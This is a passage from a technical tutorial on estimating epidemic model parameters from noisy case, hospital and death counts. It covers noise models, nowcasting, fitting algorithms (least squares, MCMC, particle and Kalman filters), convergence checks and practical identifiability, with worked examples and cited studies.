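Fixing a parameter is the simplest remedy and probably the easiest to misuse. The data determine β/ρ, so fixing ρ makes β identifiable, but any error in ρ causes a proportional error in β. If S(0) is unknown and the modeller sets ρ at twice its true value, the estimate of β also doubles. The fit is equally good, so the modeller could not detect the mistake from it.

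Merging parameters means estimating only the combinations that the data determine. For the SEIR model, one can count everyone on the scale of reported cases by writing s = ρS, e = ρE, i = ρI and b = β/(ρN):

ds/dt = −bsi

de/dt = bsi − σe

di/dt = σe − γi

The reported series is now σe. Neither ρ nor N appears in the equations, and b, σ and γ are all identifiable. The current reproduction number, bs/γ, is also identifiable, even though β and the number of susceptible people are not. Future reported cases depend only on these identifiable quantities, which is why a model that fails the test can still produce good short-term forecasts of the series it was fitted to. Alsammani states the general rule that data determine a prediction if it depends on the parameters only through identifiable combinations. However, the merged model cannot be used to estimate how many people have been infected,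 or the share of infections that lead to a hospital bed.

### Limits of the test

A model that passes the structural identifiability test can still be wrong, because the test takes the model's equations as given. These include random mixing and a constant ρ, neither of which held in Connecticut.

Identifiability also depends on which processes a model includes. All the models above assume that residents catch the virus only from other residents, but real regions also import infections. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (Asaduzzaman, 2026) studies epidemics that spread at random through a network of contacts, where a parameter is identifiable if no other value gives the same probability distribution for the data. When the record of contacts is incomplete, infections from outside can be confused with transmission inside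 the population. A model that omits imports does not have this ambiguity, because it counts every imported case as local transmission.

Passing a structural identifiability test does not mean that a parameter can be estimated with useful precision from a short, noisy series. The result would be the same whether ρ changed the growth rate by 0.1 per day or by one billionth per day.

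## Estimating the parameters from noisy counts

Real counts scatter around any curve a model can produce, but the observation model introduced earlier gave only an expected count for each day. Before fitting, a modeller has to specify how much scatter to expect, so that the model assigns a probability to every count the region might report.

### From infections to an expected count

With a fixed delay of nine days, the example region's case count for today came to 43. Suppose instead that a quarter of the reports appear 5 days after infection, half after 9 days and the rest after 13. The region had 255 new infections 5 days ago, 171 nine days ago and 114 thirteen days ago, so the expected count for today, μ, is

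μ = 0.25 × (0.25 × 255 + 0.5 × 171 + 0.25 × 114) = 44

Spreading the delay raises the figure slightly because the quick reports come from more recent days, when there were more infections.

Hospital data require more modelling steps to link them to infections. *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps in the University of Warwick's model, which covered seven English regions, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The model calculates admissions as a share of symptomatic infections, spread over the delay from symptoms to admission. Occupancy is the sum of past admissions, each weighted by the chance that the patient is still in a bed. Deaths are a share of admissions after a further delay. The delays came from national patient records, but the model matched all the regions only when each was allowed its own risks of admission and death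 and its own typical length of stay.

### Poisson and negative binomial noise

The simplest noise model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives a count of y the probability

P(y) = μ^y e^(−μ) / y!

The likelihood of a parameter set is the probability it gives to the whole observed series. If the daily errors are independent, this is the product of the daily probabilities, and modellers work with its logarithm:

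ℓ = Σ [y(t) ln μ(t) − μ(t) − ln y(t)!]

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which is right if people turn up in the data independently of one another. Surveillance counts are usually more erratic, or overdispersed, because laboratories send results in batches and infections come in clusters. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with one more parameter, φ:

variance = μ + μ²/φ

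A small φ means a lot of extra noise, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as φ grows. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) treats φ = 50 as moderate noise and φ = 10 as high noise. The table shows the standard deviation of a daily count under each assumption.

| Expected count | Poisson | φ = 50 | φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
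| 44 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 15 |
| 440 | 21 | 66 | 141 |

Under the Poisson assumption, noise is 15% of the count in one region but only 5% in a region with ten times as many cases. With φ = 10, the noise in the larger region is still 32% of the count, so a Poisson fit is most overconfident where counts are large.

The choice between a Poisson and a negative binomial model also affects the uncertainty in the parameter estimates. Suppose a modeller estimates the example region's growth rate from the last 14 daily counts, which rise from about 12 to 44. A Poisson fit gives a 95% interval of about 0.073 to 0.127 per day, or doubling times between 5.4 and 9.5 days. If φ is 10, a negative binomial fit gives about 0.05 to 0.15 per day, or doubling times between 4.6 and 14 days. In that case the Poisson estimate is still right on average, but its 95% interval would contain the true growth rate only about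 70% of the time.

Modellers of the same epidemic have chosen different noise distributions. Keeling and colleagues used a Poisson for British hospital data and deaths. To check it, they compared daily hospital deaths with a moving average of the surrounding days and found squared deviations about as large as the mean, as expected under a Poisson. *Refining epidemiological forecasts with simple scoring rules* uses a negative binomial for UK deaths. *Modeling the impact of national and regional lockdowns*, a study of France in spring 2020, also uses a negative binomial for hospital admissions, with a separate dispersion parameter for each region. The negative binomial is the safer default because it allows for variance greater than the mean, which the Poisson does not, and can still come very close to a Poisson if that fits the data.

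### Fitting several series together

To fit cases, admissions and deaths jointly, a modeller usually adds up their log-likelihoods and looks for the parameters that maximise the total. The noise assumed for each series determines its weight, so the modeller doesn't have to choose weights explicitly. A series with large counts and little assumed noise dominates the sum.

Suppose that over the last two weeks cases in the example region have grown at 0.10 per day, while admissions, now about five a day, have grown at only 0.05. A model with a single growth rate has to compromise. If admissions have Poisson noise, the estimate depends on the noise assumed for cases:

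| Noise assumed for cases | Joint growth rate (per day) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.093 | 7.5 |
| Negative binomial, φ = 10 | 0.082 | 8.5 |
| Negative binomial, φ = 2 | 0.066 | 10.5 |

If cases are growing faster only because testing has expanded, all three estimates are wrong. Infections are then growing at 0.05, and the model needs an ascertainment fraction that changes over time.

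Keeling and colleagues tested how the choice of data affected their estimate of London's growth rate on 10 June 2020. They refitted the model to deaths, to admissions, to bed occupancy, to deaths and admissions together, and to all the data, keeping antibody surveys in every fit. Deaths alone gave the widest range of growth rates. Admissions gave similar estimates with or without deaths, and the researchers suggested that an accurate admissions series may be the best single guide to recent growth. When they no longer counted as admissions people who had tested positive before arriving, many of whom were by then coming in for other reasons, the estimated growth rate fell slightly and the estimated number of infections fell more.

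Adding log-likelihoods also assumes that the errors in the series are independent, given the parameters. Keeling and colleagues made this assumption, but Corbella, Presanis and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Epidemics from Multiple Dependent Data via Pseudo-Marginal Methods*, argue that it fails for data on successive stages of illness. Intensive-care patients are a subset of hospital patients. If, by chance, 20 people are in hospital instead of the expected 14, intensive care will probably have more patients too, and a likelihood that treats the two series as independent counts the same chance excess twice. Corbella and colleagues found that a model that ignores this dependence understates the uncertainty in the parameters, compared with one that includes it.

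Hospital occupancy counts also overlap from one day to the next. With 14 admissions a day and a mean stay of ten days, a hospital system holds about 140 patients, of whom about 126 were already there the day before. Fitting these counts with an independent Poisson likelihood for each day means treating all 140 patients as new observations. Fitting daily admissions instead, where a region publishes them, avoids most of this repeated counting.

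Some teams fit their models in stages so that a less trusted data series cannot affect the transmission estimate. The French study first estimated the transmission rate, the initial state of the epidemic and the effect of lockdown from admissions alone. It then adjusted each region's risks of intensive care and death. The drawback is that death data can no longer be used to correct an error in the first stage.

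### Correcting incomplete recent counts

When a region lists cases by date of test or first symptoms, late reports leave its newest counts too low. Suppose the latest day's count is 50% complete and the previous day's is 80% complete, in line with the German assumptions about laboratory delays. The example region would then show 22 cases instead of 44 for the latest day, and 32 instead of 40 for the day before. Fitting the 14 days of counts without correcting for the delays would give a growth rate of 0.071 per day instead of 0.10, and a doubling time of almost ten days instead of seven.

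Dropping the incomplete days avoids this error but loses the newest information. The alternative, called nowcasting, estimates the missing part from past reporting. A modeller can compare old versions of the dataset with later ones to calculate F(d), the average share of a day's final count that is reported within d days. Dividing the current count by F(d) gives an estimate of the final count, so if F(d) is 0.5, 22 reports give an estimate of 44.

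Dividing a recent count by F(d), the fraction of cases reported within d days, makes it look as reliable as the older counts, even if only half its reports have arrived. It is better to leave the data alone and multiply the expected count by F(d) in the observation model. If the model expects 44 cases and half should have been reported by now, the likelihood compares the 22 reports received with an expected 22, and that day has less influence on the fit. Both methods fail if reporting speeds up or slows down, as it may over a holiday, so F(d) needs to be re-estimated regularly and treated as uncertain.

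Counts by date of report have different faults, such as weekly cycles and late batches. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* used a regression to correct such biases in mpox counts from New York and San Francisco before fitting any epidemic model. The French team also removed the weekly pattern from admissions before fitting. A modeller can instead include weekday effects in the observation model, so that their uncertainty carries through to the other estimates.

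### Why cumulative counts give false precision

Cumulative totals form smooth curves that are easy to fit, and many modellers have fitted them, but each total includes all the earlier counts. If a laboratory enters 30 old results on one day, the daily series has one unusual value, but every total from then on is 30 higher. A method that assumes independent errors treats those totals as separate pieces of evidence that agree with each other.

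In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 epidemics, each 39 weeks long, at each of three levels of reporting noise, using an SEIR model in which infections occur at random. They then fitted the non-random version of the model to each epidemic twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the running totals, and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the reproduction number each time.

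The estimates showed little bias with either kind of data, because both curves grow at a rate set by the reproduction number. But the 99% intervals from cumulative data were far too narrow, containing the true value only about 25% of the time. Adding up the counts also smoothed away most of the reporting noise, so the cumulative fits greatly underestimated it and appeared to match the data very well.

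Published estimates show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of models of the 2014 outbreak, found that the median interval for the reproduction number was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts. The comparison used only 16 estimates from different models, so it could not establish the cause without the simulation. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* notes that most of these models, especially the early ones, used cumulative national data.

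Researchers continued to fit models to cumulative counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Importance of untested infectious individuals for interventions to suppress COVID-19* describes a model with six free parameters fitted to just 15 days of daily cases and cumulative deaths. For the UK, *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* reports that using new cases and deaths instead of totals made the overdispersion in the data clearer. Researchers can easily avoid fitting totals by subtracting each one from the next and fitting the differences.

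### Least squares and maximum likelihood

Least squares is the oldest of the fitting methods in common use. It looks for the parameters that minimise

Σ [y(t) − μ(t)]²

The computer starts from a guess, solves the model's equations, changes the parameters in a direction that reduces the sum, and repeats until no small change reduces it further. This can end in a local minimum, where the sum is smaller than at nearby parameter values but larger than at some set further away. Chen, Rapti and colleagues (2024), in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models*, therefore ran each fit from 10 random starting points and kept the result with the smallest error.

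Starting the search from several points can also reveal an ambiguity in the model. In one test, Chen and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to a noise-free series of infectious people and got different values for the rate of leaving the latent stage depending on where the search began. This was the swap between the latent and infectious periods described in the previous section. The second solution needed 28,283 susceptible people in a population of 9,039, which a sensible upper limit would have ruled out, but the search allowed up to 30,000.

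Least squares is quick and needs no explicit statistical model, but it implicitly assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance every day. Days with high counts therefore dominate the fit. A 10% error on a day with 440 cases adds 100 times as much to the sum of squares as a 10% error on a day with 44. Chen and colleagues avoided this by minimising relative errors.

Maximum likelihood replaces the sum of squares with the log-likelihood and maximizes it using the same kind of search. If the errors are normal with constant variance, the two methods give identical estimates. But maximum likelihood also lets the modeller use a negative binomial and estimate φ along with the other parameters. *Predicting and forecasting the impact of local outbreaks of COVID-19* fitted an eight-parameter hospital model this way, using L-BFGS-B, a standard search algorithm that keeps every parameter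 within set limits. It first used the relationship between hospital deaths and discharges to fix the ratio of two parameters, which made the remaining search easier.

Both methods return a single best set of values, so the modeller has to estimate the uncertainty separately. One way is to use the profile likelihood, which shows how much worse the fit becomes as one parameter moves away from its best value. Another is the bootstrap, which involves simulating new datasets by adding noise to the fitted curve, refitting the model to each, and measuring the spread of the estimates. Chen and colleagues usually did this 200 times. Their results varied greatly with the amount of noise added. Reducing it from 5% to 1% improved the least-squares estimates but made the maximum-likelihood estimates of one parameter unacceptable. A modeller should therefore estimate the noise from the data instead of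 picking a convenient figure.

### Bayesian sampling

Bayesian methods are used to find all the parameter values that are reasonably compatible with the data. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the modeller believed beforehand, perhaps based on outside studies. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives, up to a constant, the posterior distribution, which describes what to believe after seeing the data.

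For an epidemic model, nobody can write the posterior down as a formula, so modellers draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm:

1. Start from some set of parameter values and calculate prior times likelihood.
2. Propose a small random change and calculate the same product for the new values.
3. If the product is higher, accept the change. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. A drop of 1 in the logarithm means a 37% chance.
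4. Record the current values, whether or not they changed, and return to step 2.

After an initial stretch that the modeller discards, the chain visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. The recorded values give an interval for any quantity the model can calculate, including hidden states. Newer samplers such as the No-U-Turn Sampler use the slope of the posterior to propose longer moves that are still likely to be accepted.

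This method takes a lot of computing time because each proposed set of parameter values requires solving the equations again. Keeling and colleagues reduced this time by separating the parameters that drive transmission from those that only convert infections into hospital counts. They could then try many values of the conversion parameters for each solution of the equations. They also started each new run from the results of the previous one, because new data arrived daily.

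Chen and colleagues found MCMC more robust overall than the methods that return a single best estimate. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, found neither approach consistently better. They compared least squares plus bootstrap with MCMC on two simulated epidemics and four historical ones, assuming normal errors for both methods. In the real outbreaks, least squares did well after the peak, but before it tended to be less accurate than the Bayesian fits. In one simulated epidemic, with data ending just after the peak, the 95% intervals from least squares contained none of the later counts at one forecast horizon and 30% at the other, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them.

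Part of that gap may come from how Karami and colleagues built their forecast intervals. As they describe the bootstrap, the intervals reflect only the spread of the refitted curves and leave out the noise in future counts, so they are bound to be too narrow. Their COVID-19 example deserves little weight because it gives Switzerland a population of 47 million, more than five times the real figure.

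### Random epidemics and particle filters

All the methods so far suit a deterministic model, in which one set of parameters always produces the same epidemic. In a stochastic model, infections and recoveries happen at random, and the equations give only their average rates. The difference is greatest when numbers are small. With R = 2.1, a single imported infection always starts an epidemic in the deterministic version of the example model, but 48% of such introductions die out in the stochastic version. Once the region has 420 new infections a day, chance alone changes the daily count by only about 20.

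A deterministic fit treats every gap between curve and data as reporting error. But if a gap arises because a large gathering infected 200 people, those people go on to infect others and change the later course of the epidemic, which a reporting error does not do. King and colleagues concluded that modellers should prefer stochastic models in most circumstances and avoid deterministic forecasts, whose uncertainty grows too slowly with time. Keeling and colleagues defended deterministic equations for large populations with plenty of infection, but accepted that low levels may need a stochastic model. They also acknowledged that their published forecast intervals left out random transmission and reporting noise, and that including these would have made the intervals far wider.

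As a compromise, Corbella and colleagues' model of the 2017–18 influenza season in England treats transmission as deterministic, because millions of people are involved, but treats who enters hospital and intensive care, and who appears in the data, as random. This seems sensible for most regional models, since regions often have thousands of infections but only a handful of admissions.

The likelihood of a stochastic model is hard to calculate, because it averages over every course the epidemic might have taken. A particle filter estimates it with many simulated epidemics, called particles, that share the same parameters. Each day, the filter moves every particle forward at random, gives it a weight equal to the probability of the observed count given that particle's state, and then draws a new set of particles in proportion to those weights.

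On a day when the region reports 44 cases, three particles might have expected counts of 30, 44 and 60. With Poisson noise, the probabilities of that report are 0.0035, 0.060 and 0.0057. Their average, 0.023, is the day's contribution to the likelihood. When the particles are redrawn, each new one has an 87% chance of being a copy of the second, so most of the simulated epidemics that continue are ones that match the data.

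Multiplying the daily averages gives an estimate of the likelihood, which the modeller can use inside MCMC. Knock and colleagues used this combination, called particle MCMC, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitting each of England's seven health service regions separately. Their data included hospital, care-home and community deaths, swab tests and antibody surveys. The method takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 particles and 10,000 proposals require ten million simulated epidemics. Such a large model is also hard for outsiders to check. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt it independently and counted 684 states per region in its simplest version. They warned that each added mechanism brings assumptions whose interactions become harder to test.

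Iterated filtering uses the same particle filter to find the maximum-likelihood estimate. The algorithm gives each particle slightly different parameters and makes small random changes to them each simulated day. Particles whose parameters fit the data better are more likely to be redrawn. The algorithm then starts again from the surviving values with smaller random changes, and after many passes the parameters settle near the maximum of the likelihood. King and colleagues fitted their stochastic Ebola model this way and reported that it was neither particularly difficult nor time-consuming.

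### Ensemble Kalman filters

An ensemble Kalman filter also runs many simulated epidemics side by side, but it corrects them instead of selecting among them. Suppose the ensemble's predictions for today average 51 cases with a variance of 100, and the region reports 44, with a reporting variance of 44. The filter moves the predictions towards the report by a fraction

100 / (100 + 44) = 0.69

of the difference, so their average falls from 51 to about 46. It also adjusts quantities that nobody observed, according to how strongly they vary with the predicted count across the ensemble. If the covariance between β and the predicted count is 0.2, the average β moves by 0.2/144 × (44 − 51), from 0.42 to 0.41.

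Because the method discards no runs, a modest ensemble can handle many unknowns and update quickly with each new count. However, the correction is linear and suited to roughly normal distributions. It can push a state below zero or above the population, and it works less well when counts are small and skewed.

*Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* reports that Shaman and colleagues used one version of the method to forecast influenza in 108 US cities and showed that they could predict the timing of the peak four to six weeks ahead. But the forecasts were sensitive to the factor, corresponding to ρ, that converted the model's infections into the surveillance data. In some cities the model's total infections even exceeded the number of inhabitants.

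### Simulation-based inference

For some models, even a particle filter is impractical. Simulation-based inference needs only the ability to generate artificial data. Jang and colleagues compared four such methods in 2026:

- Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, and keeps the parameters whose data come closest to the real series. The version they used narrows the search in rounds.
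- Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a neural network on pairs of parameters and simulated data until it can turn a dataset directly into a posterior distribution.
- NPE-LSTM first passes the data through a second network designed for sequences, which condenses each time series into 30 numbers.
- Preconditioned NPE (PNPE) spends half its simulations on ABC to find a promising range of parameters, then trains the network within that range.

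They tested these methods on an SEIR model, an Ebola model with hospital transmission, and a 76-compartment COVID-19 model with testing and isolation. For each model they drew 10 sets of true parameters and ran every method with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 simulations. For the two smaller models they also ran conventional MCMC and used its posterior as the standard for comparison.

On the SEIR model, PNPE came closest to the MCMC posterior. A classifier trained to tell PNPE samples from MCMC samples scored 0.55, where 0.5 means guessing. The table compares the methods by weighted interval score under negative binomial noise with φ = 50. The score penalizes wide intervals and misses, so lower is better.

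| Method (Jang and colleagues) | SEIR model | Ebola model, one choice of data |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 294 | 74 |
| NPE | 75 | 38 |
| NPE-LSTM | 80 | 38 |
| PNPE | 64 | 35 |

The ranking of the methods changed with the problem. On the 76-compartment model, ABC and PNPE predicted the central values competitively but had worse interval scores than the other two. On data from San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, the 95% intervals from ABC were wide and contained every observation. Those from PNPE and NPE-LSTM contained only 87%, so the neural methods were too confident when applied to real instead of simulated data.

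When Jang and colleagues treated the SEIR model's initial conditions as unknown, the model was non-identifiable, and the posteriors stayed close to the priors even with 100,000 simulations.

Which method is fastest depends on how many datasets a modeller needs to analyse. ABC took about 31 seconds per SEIR dataset. NPE took longer than MCMC once training is included, but a trained network can analyse a new dataset almost instantly. That could suit an agency fitting the same model to dozens of regions every week. For one region and a model with a computable likelihood, MCMC is still the better choice. The comparison assumed complete data and deterministic epidemics, and every dataset except the 1918 series was generated by the model being fitted, so it barely tests how these methods perform when the model is wrong.

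### Signs that the fit has failed

An optimiser returns an answer even when it has not found the best fit, so the first check is to compare the results from different starting points. If only one start in ten reaches the lowest error found, a lower one may exist that no start has reached. If many starts reach the same error with different parameters, the search has worked, but the data are not enough to determine the parameters. An estimate exactly at its permitted limit is another warning sign, because it reflects little more than the limit the modeller chose.

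For MCMC, the standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The Gelman–Rubin statistic puts a number on this:

R̂ = √[(n − 1)/n + V/W]

Here n is the number of samples per chain, V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Chains that have converged on the same distribution give an R̂ very close to 1, and many modellers now require a value below 1.01. Suppose that two of four chains settle around σ = 0.25 and the other two around 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. R̂ is then about 5.9, although each chain looks stable by itself.

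Successive samples are also correlated, so 10,000 of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent draws. The effective sample size estimates this equivalent number of independent draws. Jang and colleagues checked both statistics for their MCMC runs, along with plots of each chain's path and the sampler's warnings about regions of parameter space it could not explore accurately.

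During a real epidemic, there is little time to check whether chains have converged. Keeling and colleagues usually ran at least 15 chains and at first checked them with the Gelman–Rubin statistic. Once the government needed results every two or three days, they stopped checking regularly and delivered estimates even when the chains might not have converged, because they judged an imperfect answer better than none.

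A particle filter fails when nearly all the weight falls on a few particles. The effective number of particles is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares, which is 1.3 for the three particles above. Running the filter several times with the same parameters also tests for this failure. If the log-likelihood changes by several units between runs, differences of that size between parameter sets can't be distinguished from the filter's own random error, and the filter needs more particles. An ensemble Kalman filter fails in a similar way when its members become almost identical, because it then barely responds to new counts.

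The most general test is to simulate data with known parameters, fit the simulated data in the same way as the real data, and count how often the intervals contain the true values. This can expose faults anywhere in the fitting procedure, as it did for cumulative counts, but it cannot show that the model itself is wrong. To check the model, King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics from their fitted Ebola model and compared the correlation between successive weeks' cases with that in the real data. The real counts for Guinea and Liberia were much smoother from week to week than almost all the simulated ones, so these outbreaks were not behaving like a simple SEIR epidemic, even though the fitted curves had followed the overall trend well.

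## Which parameters the real data determine

A fit can pass every convergence check and still leave some parameters almost unconstrained. Practical identifiability describes how far a parameter can change before the fit to noisy, limited data becomes noticeably worse. Two calculations on the example region show where this problem usually occurs.

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, a case curve provides only one number about transmission, its growth rate r. The SEIR equations convert it into a reproduction number:

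R = (1 + r × latent period)(1 + r × infectious period)

At r = 0.10 per day, the answer depends on the two periods:

| Mean latent period (days) | Mean infectious period (days) | R | β (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.21 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.24 |

All three rows produce the same exponential curve, so they fit early counts equally well, even though R is 14% higher and β is 43% lower in the last row than in the first. The growth rate is also uncertain. Two weeks of Poisson counts give an interval of 0.073 to 0.127 per day, which corresponds to an R between 1.8 and 2.5 if the periods are 4 and 5 days.

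The other calculation concerns ascertainment, ρ, which can be estimated only from the slowdown that occurs as the number of susceptible people falls. The table compares the true ρ of 0.25 with a value of 0.05, assuming that everyone starts susceptible, β stays constant and reports arrive without delay.

| Reported cases so far | Infected if ρ = 0.25 | Infected if ρ = 0.05 | Growth rate if ρ = 0.25 | Growth rate if ρ = 0.05 |
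|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| 20,000 | 8% | 40% | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 100% | 0.066 | Impossible |

At 1,000 reported cases, the two growth rates differ by less than 0.003 per day. That is far too small to detect, because the region is then reporting about 100 cases a day, and two weeks of such counts determine the growth rate only to within about ±0.018 per day, even with just Poisson noise. At 20,000 cases, the difference is large enough to detect despite considerable noise. At 50,000 cases, ρ = 0.05 is impossible because everyone in the region would already have been infected. The data can therefore distinguish the two values of ρ, but only after the epidemic has infected a large part of the population.

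### Sensitivity and the Fisher information matrix

The quickest diagnostic measures how strongly the expected counts respond to each parameter. The modeller solves the equations at the best-fit values, raises one parameter slightly, solves them again and records the change in each day's expected count. After doing this for every parameter, the modeller combines the results in the Fisher information matrix, whose entry for parameters i and j is

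F(i, j) = Σ [∂μ(t)/∂θ(i)] × [∂μ(t)/∂θ(j)] / v(t)

Here θ(i) is the i-th parameter, μ(t) is the expected count on day t and v(t) is its variance. The inverse of the matrix gives approximate variances and correlations of the estimates. An eigenvalue close to zero means that the parameters can change together in some way that hardly alters the expected counts.

The example region has such a combination. Raising β by 10% increases the early growth rate by about 0.016, and raising γ by 15% lowers it by the same amount. After both changes, β is 0.462 and γ is 0.23, but growth is still 0.100 per day. Early counts therefore cannot determine either rate, however well the curve fits.

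The method takes little computation, but it describes the fit only near the best estimate. Chen and colleagues, who used a similar matrix, point out that its eigenvalues cannot reveal a second solution elsewhere, such as one with the latent and infectious periods swapped. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, warn that the underlying linear approximation can mislead even for simple nonlinear models.

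The matrix also helps modelers decide what to measure. In an SEIR example, *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* found that observing more of the model's variables made every parameter practically identifiable. One of the extra variables was the number of people in the latent period, which health departments do not count.

### Profile likelihood

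A profile likelihood takes longer to compute but does not rely on a linear approximation. To profile ρ, for example, a modeller would:

1. Choose a grid of values for ρ, say from 0.05 to 1.
2. Fix ρ at one of them and refit all the other parameters.
3. Record the log-likelihood of that fit, and repeat for the rest of the grid.
4. Keep the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. These make up an approximate 95% confidence interval.

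*Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* applies the same procedure to the sum of squared errors, where an identifiable parameter has a U-shaped profile that rises above a threshold. If the profile stays below the threshold on one side, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction. In the example region, with two weeks of Poisson counts up to the 1,000th reported case, the profile would look flat because moving ρ from 0.25 to 0.05 would lower the log-likelihood by less than 0.05.

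Mattamira and Prosper Feldman note that profiles depend on a correctly specified likelihood, and that profiling parameters one at a time may miss problems caused by interactions between them. Modellers can reduce that risk by keeping the refitted values from step 2, which show how the other parameters changed to compensate.

### Refitting simulated data

Refitting a model to simulated data can expose faults in the fitting procedure, and the scatter of the estimates measures how identifiable the parameters are. In *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model*, Saucedo, Laubmeier and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 datasets at each of several noise levels up to 30%. They counted a parameter as practically identifiable if its average relative error was no larger than the noise in the data.

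Daily new infections gave the best results, followed by the number of people currently infectious and then cumulative infections. More frequent data and data from around the peak also helped. The pass mark is only a convention, however. With 30% noise, a parameter passes even if its estimates are wrong by 25% on average, which may be useless for planning. Saucedo and colleagues also started every search from the true parameter values, which makes the search less likely to end at a wrong solution and the test easier than real fitting.

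The type of simulated noise matters at least as much. The usual method adds independent errors to each day of a smooth curve. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman compared this method with 1,000 random SIR epidemics for each of 16 parameter combinations, in a population of 1,000. In the random epidemics, errors on successive days were strongly correlated, because an outbreak that starts slowly stays behind the average curve for a long time. Independent noise understated the variation in all 16 cases and made the parameters look more identifiable than they were.

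They corrected for this by randomly shifting the smooth curve in time and height, which reproduced the variation about as well as full random simulation. Like other effects of chance, the problem is probably smaller once thousands of people are infectious.

### Comparing the posterior with the prior

After a Bayesian fit, the modeller can plot each parameter's posterior distribution over its prior. If the two look alike, the data have added almost no information about that parameter. A narrow posterior may only reflect a narrow prior, so the modeller should check the prior's width and refit with a wider one to see whether the estimate changes.

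Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, turned this comparison into a number. For a quantity u with true value u*, they calculate

δ = average of [log P(u* given the data) − log P(u*)]

over many simulated datasets. Suppose the prior for ρ is uniform between 0.05 and 1 and the posterior is uniform between 0.20 and 0.30. The density at the true value of 0.25 has risen by a factor of 9.5, so δ is 2.25 in natural logarithms. A δ of zero means that the data have taught the modeller nothing, and a negative δ means that the posterior has moved away from the truth. Since the calculation needs the true value, it works only on simulated outbreaks. It is therefore a way to find out in advance what a given surveillance system could reveal.

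### Good fits with wrong hidden states

Planners often need a hidden state, such as the number of undetected infections, more than any parameter. Gallo and colleagues proposed three measures that cover both. Each describes what happens to the model's curves when the parameters change slightly:

- σ is how far the measured curves move per unit change in the parameters, in the direction that moves them least. A high σ is good, because it means that the data constrain every combination of parameters.
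- η is how far the hidden curves move under that same change. A low η is good.
- μ is the largest possible ratio of movement in the hidden curves to movement in the measured ones, over all directions. It limits how much an error in the data can grow on its way to the hidden states, so a low μ is good.

(This σ and μ have nothing to do with the latent rate and the expected count, which share their symbols.)

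One study applied identifiability measures to a four-compartment model in which infectious people either have symptoms or do not. Surveillance tracks the symptomatic and recovered groups, while the susceptible and asymptomatic groups are hidden. With five unknowns, identifiability was best when 51% of new infections were asymptomatic and worst when 86% were. In the worst case, a 30% change in the parameters barely changed the curves for the tracked groups but greatly changed those for the hidden groups.

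Other settings of the model produced four different regimes:

| Case | Parameters | Hidden states | σ | η | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poorly determined | Well determined | 0.0096 | 0.012 | 34 |
| B | Well determined | Well determined | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| C | Poorly determined | Poorly determined | 0.013 | 0.36 | 29 |
| D | Well determined | Poorly determined | 0.091 | 1.4 | 15 |

Case D shows that a modeller can estimate the parameters reasonably well and still get the hidden states wrong. Gallo and colleagues class the hidden states in Case A as well determined because η is low, but η covers only one direction of change. Case A's μ of 34, the highest in the table, means that in some other direction the hidden curves move 34 times as far as the measured ones. It would be safer to trust hidden states only when both η and μ are low. The modeller also has to estimate nine unknowns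 in Cases A and C, but only five in B and D.

To see how this affects a fit, Gallo and colleagues simulated 50 days of data from case C, with 3% noise on the symptomatic series, and treated every parameter as unknown. They ran a least-squares fit from 500 random starting points and kept the 65 results with a relative error of 2.5% or less. These fits matched the measured series very well but substantially overestimated new asymptomatic infections. A Bayesian fit with flat priors also matched the measured series well but greatly underestimated those infections. Someone using only one of the two methods would not have seen the error. For the Bayesian fit, the researchers used the fitting error in place of a proper likelihood, which makes the width of its intervals hard to interpret.

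The nine-compartment model of Italy, whose 40 best fits disagreed about undetected infections, shows the same problem with real data. It covered the 134 days from 24 February to 6 July 2020. Gallo and colleagues treated all its parameters as unknown and let some of the transmission and detection rates change on ten dates, mostly when the government changed its restrictions or testing policy. The 40 fits show that very different hidden epidemics are compatible with the same official figures. They do not show how likely each epidemic is, because the spread of the fits depends on where the searches started and on the chosen cut-off. Gallo and colleagues concluded that this uncertainty about asymptomatic infections makes the model questionable for choosing policies.

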